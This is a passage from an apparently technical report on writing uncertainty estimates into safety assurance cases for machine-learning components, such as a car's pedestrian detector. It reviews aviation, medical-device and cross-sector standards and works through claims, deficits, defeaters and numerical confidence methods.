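In the example, a separate step can reject an image for being too dark or too noisy before the network processes it, which may put the car into a safe state. High uncertainty could be another reason for rejection. Developers also train many candidate networks and keep the one with the best balance of misses and false detections. The other candidates could serve as an ensemble to estimate uncertainty with little extra work, but they may make the same mistakes because they share training images and all start from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck.

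Third, PAS 8800 requires developers to report to the vehicle's designers any part of the input space where the component fails its requirements. In Hawkins's fog test, the chosen network keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. If real fog can be thicker than that, the developers have to improve the component or negotiate a limit on the fog in which the car may drive. The report should also include checks for bias, such as the average error for each group of images.

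### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still turning its guidance on machine learning into rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sets out where the work stood in September:

- The agency published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.
- Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, from March 2024, gives guidance on AI that assists people or cooperates with them.
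- Proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, extends the guidance to advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second formal proposal would follow in 2026, but the September paper lists only the first. Proposed Issue 03 also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols. EASA (2026) accepted comments on Issue 03 until 12 August.

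The September paper calls for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. This includes testing, control of the training data, monitoring in service and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Its suggested questions for regulators include whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will detect a change in the data. It does not mention uncertainty estimates or distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

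Two of the expected properties still concern what an ensemble leaves out. *Generalisation* means the model performs well on new data from its intended domain, and tests of it count errors from both bias and variance. *Robustness* means performance holds up when inputs change, for example in haze. An applicant can demonstrate both properties without reporting an epistemic uncertainty estimate, and an estimate that looks good is no substitute for demonstrating either.

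The paper also has a principle that could apply to the estimates themselves. If an approved organisation uses an AI tool and independently checks all its output, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it is fit for that use. If the organisation relies on the output without this check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Suppose a manufacturer uses a learned error predictor to decide which test images its staff will inspect. Staff won't check an image that the predictor wrongly marks as safe, so the manufacturer is relying on the predictor and should need evidence that it works.

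EASA has considered the validity of uncertainty estimates. *CoDANN II*, a research report on neural networks by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, examines a component that detects other aircraft visually, and its chapter on safety assessment has a section on "uncertainty estimation and validation". But the report does not set rules, and EASA generally leaves the method to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives, and says that how to achieve them is an open question.

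### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. FDA guidance is not binding, but it describes what the agency would like to see in an application to sell a device. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, test the model's performance in relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor it after release.

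Such tests measure how often the device fails, but not how uncertain its output is for a particular patient. A manufacturer that displays an uncertainty estimate for each patient needs to test that estimate separately.

Testing a model together with its uncertainty threshold matters most when the uncertainty estimate determines who assesses a case. In the Dutch breast-screening scheme, the AI model's result is used alone when its uncertainty is below a threshold. The threshold therefore affects how many cancers the scheme misses, and testing the model without it would not measure this effect.

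In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use. Devices that diagnose or measure must be accurate enough for their purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of their accuracy. Those limits have to account for noise and bias, so an epistemic estimate alone is not enough to set them.

### Rules that apply across sectors

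ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, published the technical report TR 5469 on functional safety and AI in 2024. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) summarises its scope as the properties, risk factors, methods and processes involved in using AI in safety functions. TR 5469 classifies a system by what the AI does and by how far existing safety standards can be used to show that the technology is safe. For the simplest class, existing standards are enough. Because a technical report is only informative, TR 5469 does not require anyone to estimate uncertainty or validate an estimate.

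The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, continues the series under the same title and can contain requirements. Part 3, which is to provide examples of application, entered the work programme in May 2024.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. As adopted, the Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. These duties concern the system's performance as a whole, and the provider can meet them without splitting the system's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

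People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. An uncertainty display might help, but Jabbour and colleagues' test of a deferral message on clinicians is a reason to check how such a display affects users. EASA similarly warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The Act applies to cars and aircraft mainly through their own sectors' legislation. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules under that legislation. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. A manufacturer of the pedestrian component therefore has to follow the vehicle approval rules, which may later include similar duties.

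### What each document leaves open

| Document | Status | What it requires or recommends | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Reduce known hazards from functional insufficiencies and search for unknown ones | Whether to use uncertainty estimates in the search |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024, under revision | Argue that the chosen safety measures work and report known weaknesses; uncertainty quantification is an optional measure | The method, its threshold and the test of its validity |
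| UL 4600 | Published | Provide a safety case that addresses the listed topics | The methods and the numerical targets |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 and Concept Paper | Proposal from 2025; Issue 02 final, Issue 03 proposed in 2026 | Show safe performance, generalisation and robustness in the declared domain | The tools and processes, including any uncertainty method |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Issued as a draft in January 2025 | Describe the model and data, test performance in patient groups and plan monitoring | How to demonstrate that an estimate for one patient is valid |
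| EU Medical Device Regulation | Adopted in 2017 | Ensure reliable performance and state the limits of accuracy | How to separate noise, bias and variance |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024; work on TS 22440 began the same year | Nothing binding; it describes methods and classes of AI use | The choice of methods and the evidence for them |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties in phases | Achieve and declare appropriate accuracy, and enable human oversight | Whether to estimate uncertainty and how to present it |

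## Writing uncertainty estimates into the assurance case

Because the standards leave the method to the developer, the engineer has to decide how to use an uncertainty estimate in the assurance case. The estimate can be a design feature that reduces risk, evidence about the model, or a guide to collecting more data, and each use needs a different justification.

### Three jobs for one estimate

The estimate is a design feature when it triggers an action, such as braking when the networks disagree. To support its use in the assurance case, the engineer records how many failures the monitor detected, how early it detected them, how many false alarms it raised and what the car did after each alarm. The engineer doesn't have to show that the estimate measures epistemic uncertainty, because it is useful if it rises before failures in the stated conditions.

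An engineer uses the estimate as evidence about the model when citing low disagreement on the test images as a reason to believe that the network has learned its task. That argument needs an upper limit on the network's errors, which disagreement cannot provide, so low disagreement is only weak evidence for the model.

The engineer can use the estimate to choose which streets to record next. A poor estimate would then waste money but not endanger anyone directly, so modest support for its usefulness is enough. For example, the engineer could show that errors on held-out images fall further after recording the chosen streets than after recording random ones. But an engineer who stops recording because the networks agree everywhere, and cites that agreement as proof that the data are complete, is using the estimate as evidence about the model.

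Evidence that an uncertainty estimate works for one purpose does not show that it works for another. In the monitoring example, the ensemble detected 58 per cent of failures, which may justify installing it. But among the frames it accepted, the failure rate fell only from 1,000 to 442 per million, so a low uncertainty estimate is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

### Where the estimate enters the argument

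Burton and Herd combine earlier work into one argument structure for a learned component. The top claim, G1, is that the component meets its safety requirements under stated assumptions about its surroundings and the rest of the system. Five claims support it:

| Claim | What the engineer has to show | Possible use of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | The requirements are complete, and the model's limits are known | Recording known confident errors |
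| G3 | The training and test data are sufficient | Choosing what to record and label |
| G4 | The design can meet the requirements and limits the effect of remaining errors | Triggering a fallback |
| G5 | Tests show that the model meets the requirements | Evidence about the model |
| G6 | The manufacturer can deal with problems that emerge in operation | Triggering a fallback, choosing recordings to review |

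Burton and Herd mention uncertainty estimation under G4, as an addition to the model that can help run-time mechanisms deal with remaining errors. They want evidence of which types of error such mechanisms handle, and what proportion. The breakdown in the monitoring example provides this evidence, which a single catch rate would not, by showing that the monitor caught 90 per cent of failures from sparse data and 10 per cent of failures from bias.

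Under G5, the engineer may cite a property such as calibration. Burton and Herd ask researchers who propose new ways to measure or improve such a property to state how the property affects the safety requirements and how to demonstrate that it matters. If a paper reports only a better AUROC, the engineer has to work out both.

### Separating the safety argument from the confidence argument

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) divides an assurance case into two linked arguments. The safety argument covers hazards and the measures that reduce their risk. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument. When writers mix the two, almost any document seems relevant enough to include, so the case becomes long and rambling, and reviewers easily overlook its weaknesses.

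The claim that the car brakes when the networks disagree belongs in the safety argument because braking is a step in preventing a collision. The claim that the test recordings come from different drives than the training recordings belongs in the confidence argument because it affects how much an assessor should trust the catch rate.

The confidence argument addresses three kinds of doubt:

- Context: whether the stated background is right. The list of weather conditions, for example, may omit low winter sun.
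- Evidence: whether a result is trustworthy and appropriate for the claim. A test log can be free of errors and still count every detection, including those that came too late for the car to brake.
- Inference: whether the supporting claims, if true, make the main claim probably true. The monitor and the brakes may each work as specified, yet the car may still hit someone if the two together take too long.

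At each of these points, the engineer gives positive grounds for belief, identifies the assurance deficits and argues that the remaining ones are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues describe deficits as blind spots. The missing evidence might support the claim or contradict it, so the engineer can also use the list of deficits to decide where to look for counter-evidence. To accept a deficit, the engineer argues that serious counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or that the rest of the case hardly depends on the point.

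In their insulin pump example, one deficit is that patients might have altered the pumps, so that the design document no longer describes them. They accept this deficit because there are no reports of tampering and the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The lack of reports is weak evidence if nobody has looked for tampering.

### What a statistical interval settles

Suppose a test of the monitor includes 400 independent failures of the pedestrian component, and the monitor catches 232 of them, or 58 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 53 to 63 per cent. To show what such an interval leaves open, Burton and Herd use four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow:

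| Level | What is uncertain | In the test of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome, because of chance | The monitor catches some failures and misses others |
| 2 | The probability, because the data are limited | The catch rate could be anywhere from 53 to 63% |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | The 400 failures may include too few children |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands the underlying structure | Some kinds of failure may be on nobody's list |

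The interval addresses only levels 1 and 2. Using 4,000 failures from the same streets would narrow it to about 56.5 to 59.5 per cent but would not reduce the uncertainty at levels 3 and 4. In the test, 40 per cent of failures came from bias. If that share is 50 per cent in another district, the monitor's catch rate there is $0.5\times90\%+0.5\times10\%=50\%$, which is outside both intervals.

Burton and Herd also grade the severity of uncertainty at each level on a four-step scale: certainty, mild uncertainty, severe uncertainty and ignorance. "Mild" means there is enough information for a precise judgement. In a strong assurance case, uncertainty is no worse than mild at all four levels. Their own analysis of a pedestrian detector does not meet this standard. People can define "pedestrian" only in words, which leaves severe uncertainty and possibly ignorance at level 4. The effectiveness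 of out-of-distribution detection is doubtful at levels 3 and 4, because unfamiliar inputs are rare and hard to define.

They conclude that engineers may be able to make a convincing case when the environment and task are highly uncertain but the system's behaviour is well understood, or the other way round. When both are highly uncertain, they consider a convincing case inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. A deep network that detects pedestrians on unrestricted city streets seems to be highly uncertain in both respects, so the engineer has to limit the streets where it operates or give part of the task to a simpler component.

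### A worked argument for the pedestrian component

The engineer should reject "the component knows when it does not know" as a claim in the assurance case. It includes no conditions or rate, so it is unclear what evidence would count against it. It is also false if read literally, because the five networks placed the child more than 8 metres too far away with a standard deviation of 14 centimetres.

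A better claim begins by defining a failure. A sample requirement in Burton's talk on *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* concerns detection within a sequence of images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. Following that approach, the engineer might count a failure when the component misses a pedestrian, or places one more than 3 metres too far away, in five frames in a row. The bounded claim is then:

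*In dry daylight, on the mapped urban roads, at up to 50 km/h, the installed monitor starts braking in time in at least 53 per cent of encounters in which the component fails.*

This claim leaves almost half of the failures to something else, so the car also has a lidar that can trigger the brakes. The engineer tests the whole system on 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, from drives that neither development team has used:

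| Result | Encounters |
|---|---|
| The pedestrian component fails | 400 |
| The monitor starts braking in time | 232 |
| The monitor does not, but the lidar does | 160 |
| Neither does | 8 |

Suppose the vehicle's safety analysis allows 20 unhandled failures per 100,000 encounters. Eight observed unhandled failures give an upper limit of about 14 at 95 per cent confidence, so the system meets the target in these conditions. If the lidar alone would have left 15 failures unhandled, its upper limit would be about 23, which is too high. The monitor is therefore worth having, although it misses 42 per cent of failures.

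The safety argument consists of these claims:

1. In the stated conditions, at most 20 encounters in 100,000 end in an unhandled failure. This is the top claim.
2. The monitor starts braking in time in at least 53 per cent of the component's failures.
3. The lidar triggers the brakes for a solid obstacle in the car's path, whatever its category.
4. The monitor and the lidar together leave at most 15 unhandled failures per 100,000 encounters.
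5. False alarms do not create an unreasonable risk for traffic behind the car.
6. The car leaves automated mode safely before conditions go outside the stated limits.

The safety argument depends mostly on the fourth claim, which comes from counting the joint failures directly. The second claim shows what the monitor contributes. The fifth is necessary because emergency braking can cause severe harm when triggered wrongly, as Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI*. None of the six claims depends on whether the ensemble's disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty.

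### Four deficits and what to do about them

Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to reduce a deficit: change the design, limit how people use the system, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. For the pedestrian component, the engineer can combine them as follows:

| Deficit | What the test leaves open | Evidence or restriction |
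|---|---|---|
| Bias | Whether the system fails more often for children or other small groups | Staged encounters at surveyed positions; 30 km/h near schools until the results are in |
| Missing variance | Whether another training run would give the same results | Retraining on other data and seeds; a new joint test for every version |
| Shift | Whether the results apply in other weather or another city | Rain and light sensors, a map of permitted roads, and a separate test for each city |
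| Unknown categories | What the car will meet that nobody has listed | A lidar that needs no categories; a log of objects that fit none |

The overall figure can hide a serious bias. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 encounters involve children, and so do 5 of the 8 unhandled failures. The failure rate for children is then 1 in 100, which is 50 times the permitted rate, although the top claim still holds for pedestrians as a whole. The safety argument therefore needs a separate limit for children. A calibration test like the one Hoarau proposes would not remove this deficit, because it averages over all the images that receive the same predictions.

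The ensemble's disagreement leaves out the data part of the variance, which matters when the manufacturer retrains the networks. The new networks may fail in different places, so the old count of 8 unhandled failures no longer applies. The omission does not affect the count for the current networks, because the engineer tested the same networks that the car will use and the count already includes whatever errors they learned.

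For unknown categories, Burton and Herd suggest simplifying the requirement so that the system has to detect all obstacles, human or not. This removes the need to define a pedestrian but causes more unnecessary braking. It does not help with a hazard that the lidar cannot measure, such as a hole hidden under a puddle, so some of the deficit remains.

Hawkins and colleagues also advise checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit. If the held-out images, the ensemble and an error predictor all come from recordings made on weekdays in business districts, three favourable results provide little more evidence about schoolchildren than one. Nobody can remove every deficit, so they recommend effort in proportion to the risk each one poses. Rueß and Burton similarly propose that engineers should be as certain as reasonably possible. Both rules require someone to judge when to stop,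 so the case should record who made that decision and why.

### Looking for reasons the case might be wrong

A *defeater* is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. It is more specific than a deficit. "The test includes few children" is a deficit, while "the networks agree on the wrong distance for children because they all assume adult height" is a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

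| Type | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The monitor missed a child on a test track |
| Undermining | The evidence | The software that labelled the distances has a half-metre error |
| Undercutting | The inference | A catch rate measured on dry days does not establish the rate in the wet |

Engineers have always had such doubts, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that they often deal with them only implicitly. Under the approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the team searches for defeaters systematically and records its response to each one in the finished case. One reason, according to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), is the concern that people who judge an assurance case are fallible and prone to confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*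 (Hawkins, 2025) lists the same bias as a weakness of current practice, along with writing the case after the design is finished and treating it as paperwork.

Under this approach, the team gathers evidence to refute or sustain each defeater. If the evidence sustains it, they have to change the argument or the system. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

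To test the defeater about children, the team might stage 60 encounters with child-sized dummies. If the monitor fails to trigger in 51 of them, the evidence sustains the defeater. The team could then change the system so that the lidar distance overrides the camera's within 30 metres, and repeat the test with new encounters. If the car brakes in time in all 60, its failure rate in such encounters is at most about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That still leaves a residual doubt, so the speed limit near schools should stay.

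*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale, underlying assumption and severity of each defeater, including those that the team dismisses. Suppose someone objects that the component may not recognise stilt walkers, and the team dismisses the objection because the car cannot enter streets closed for carnivals. This assumes that the map receives closures in time. If the map supplier later switches from hourly to weekly updates, the team can see from the card that they have to reconsider the objection.

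The same paper warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which are superficial objections that make a case look stronger once the team has answered them. A reviewer should therefore ask who proposed the defeaters and whether any of them led to a change.

### Putting a number on confidence

Some methods express confidence in the whole argument as a number. One counts how many of the identified doubts the team has eliminated, for example nine out of ten. Others use Bayesian inference, or belief functions, which can leave some belief uncommitted. Burton and Herd object that these methods need reliable confidence values for the parts of the argument, but that those values are uncertain and subjective.

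The objection matters because small differences in judgement can produce large differences in the result. Suppose a case needs five claims to be true, and two assessors treat the claims as independent. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each claim should be 77 per cent confident in all five ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$), while one who is 90 per cent confident in each should be only 59 per cent confident. No measurement can determine whether 90 or 95 is the right figure for "the list of road conditions is complete". Counting eliminated doubts avoids these percentages, but a team can improve its score by adding trivial doubts and eliminating them.

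Hawkins and colleagues accept that confidence can be expressed as a number, but they think engineers must first reason in words about the sources of doubt, except where the evidence is purely statistical. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess confidence from four perspectives, including logical soundness and probability. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate numerical measures to create an illusion of rigour.

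*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how to update confidence in a safety argument while the system operates. Its example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, which found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in tests before deployment. In subjective logic, these counts give a belief of 0.956 that the performance claim is true, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then add uncertainty by hand because the quality of the dataset is unknown, and they use judgement to decide how much to add.

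During operation, a *safety performance indicator* compares a measured quantity with a threshold attached to a claim. In the cone example, a frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames, the method adds the new results to the old ones, then moves some of the belief to disbelief as a penalty for violations. In the CARLA driving simulator, belief dropped after violations and recovered slowly.

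The penalty is much larger than ordinary counting would justify. One violation in ten frames gives a belief of $1/12=0.083$ that the indicator does not hold. If the method moves that share of the belief away from the claim, and we leave out the extra uncertainty, belief in the claim falls from 0.956 to 0.876. Adding the ten frames to the counts would lower it by only about 0.0002. Belief then returns to 0.956 only after about 4,400 frames without a violation, or about seven minutes at ten frames a second.

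Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this rule because they value a fast response to danger more than an exact Bayesian update. That is reasonable for an alarm, but the result is no longer an estimate of how often the detector finds cones, so an engineer should not use it in a failure-rate claim.

The indicator can also raise confidence without good reason. A frame with no cones counts as a success, so an hour on an empty road at ten frames a second would add 36,000 successes. If an engineer used the same rule for pedestrians, and every frame contained two adults and a child, a component that never detected the child would miss only a third of the people, so each frame would count as a success and confidence would rise. The engineer could avoid both problems by counting only frames that contain a pedestrian and by using a separate indicator for children.

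The simulator also provides the true position of every cone, which a car on the road does not have. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate run-time data and well-chosen thresholds, and assumes the groups of ten frames are independent. They suggest that fleet operators could use the updates to restrict operation, and engineers could use them to trigger retraining once a drop has lasted for a minimum period. Regulators might prefer periodic summaries.

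### Whether disclosing the limits is enough

Jiménez and colleagues accept the use of epistemic estimates in safety-critical decisions only if end users fully understand the limitations and AI developers acknowledge them. The developers' acknowledgment is easy to check, because they can list the limitations in the assurance case. Full understanding among end users is much harder to achieve, and it would not be enough to make the estimates acceptable in a car.

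Even if the owner's manual clearly explains the shared bias, the pedestrian, who is most at risk, never receives that explanation. The driver may receive it but cannot act on it in time. Rueß and Burton point out that emergency braking has to work without human intervention because people cannot react fast enough.

Disclosure is more useful to the engineers who design the rest of the car. If they know that the camera places children too far away, they can let the lidar override it or lower the speed near schools. They still have to take such measures, because disclosure alone doesn't compensate for the error. Burton and Herd include disclosure in G2, which requires the model's limits to be defined well enough for the whole system to behave safely. In his talk, Burton concluded that there will always be a gap between the estimated and the actual risk of a non-trivial system, and that engineers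 have to compensate for it with conservative assurance methods, measures elsewhere in the system, or both.

Relying on disclosure is easiest to justify when the user has time to act. A radiologist who knows that a model is unreliable on a rare type of tumour can ask a colleague to read the scan. The radiologist's response is then the compensating measure, so the engineer has to test it like any other. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had to confirm that they understood the deferral message, yet they missed more treatments than clinicians without AI.

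"Fully understood" is also too strict if taken literally, since nobody can fully understand a limitation that includes unknown categories. A more workable condition is that the person approving the system understands enough to make that decision and can demonstrate it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a finished safety case may no longer show such understanding, partly because of time pressure and AI-generated documents. They propose that decision-makers demonstrate that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the justification, and record what they do not understand and whether it matters. They applied the method to two scenarios about advanced AI but have not yet established whether its tests measure understanding.

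One way to test whether an assessor of the pedestrian component understands this limitation is to ask how much the ensemble's members will disagree about a child if the training data contain no children. An assessor who is sure that they will disagree strongly has not understood the limitation, however carefully the developer disclosed it.

### What should reopen the case

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) says that much of the guidance on safety cases concerns design, although a case should also cover safety in operation. Doubts raised during design easily disappear afterwards. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes a hypothetical meeting before a flight trial at which nobody can say whether a piece of equipment will work in a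 certain flight profile. The project managers had known since the design phase that the specification was missing, but they never followed it up. To prevent this, each deficit and residual doubt needs a named owner and a stated event that will reopen it.

For the pedestrian component, these events should reopen the case:

- The rate of unhandled failures is higher than the test predicted.
- The car meets a hazard or a type of object that the case does not cover.
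- An assumption stops being true, for example because electric scooters have filled the cycle lanes or the map updates arrive late.
- The manufacturer retrains a network, replaces the camera or changes a threshold.
- The manufacturer wants to sell the car in another city or allow it to drive in rain.

A change can also come from a supplier. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI applications often depend on models that other companies maintain and may update without notice, so the system in use may no longer be the one the engineer tested. A manufacturer whose monitor uses another company's vision model should store a fixed version of that model in the car.

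The manufacturer needs to set a number for the first event in advance. The test found 8 unhandled failures in 100,000 encounters, so the manufacturer would expect about 4 in the fleet's first 50,000. If the test rate is right, the chance of 8 or more is about 5 per cent, so 8 is a sensible point to start a review. Ten failures would reach the permitted rate of 20 per 100,000, and the manufacturer should then restrict the car's speed or area of use without waiting for the review to finish.

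Counting these failures is difficult because the car raises no alarm when the camera, the monitor and the lidar all miss a pedestrian. If the manufacturer reviews only recordings with alarms, it will find only failures that the system caught. People also need to review a random sample of drives without alarms. The car can also compare the camera's distance estimate for each pedestrian with the lidar's measurement a second later, when the pedestrian is closer, and save the recording if the two are inconsistent.

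Burton and Herd call this return from operation to assurance the "outer loop". When new evidence contradicts the case, the manufacturer may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until a new argument is ready. Favourable evidence can justify fewer restrictions, but Burton and Herd require the manufacturer to repeat the assurance process here too. A year without an accident near schools would therefore not be enough to lift the 30 km/h limit. The manufacturer would first have to show that the car met enough children during that year, and that it would also have braked in time at 50 km/h.
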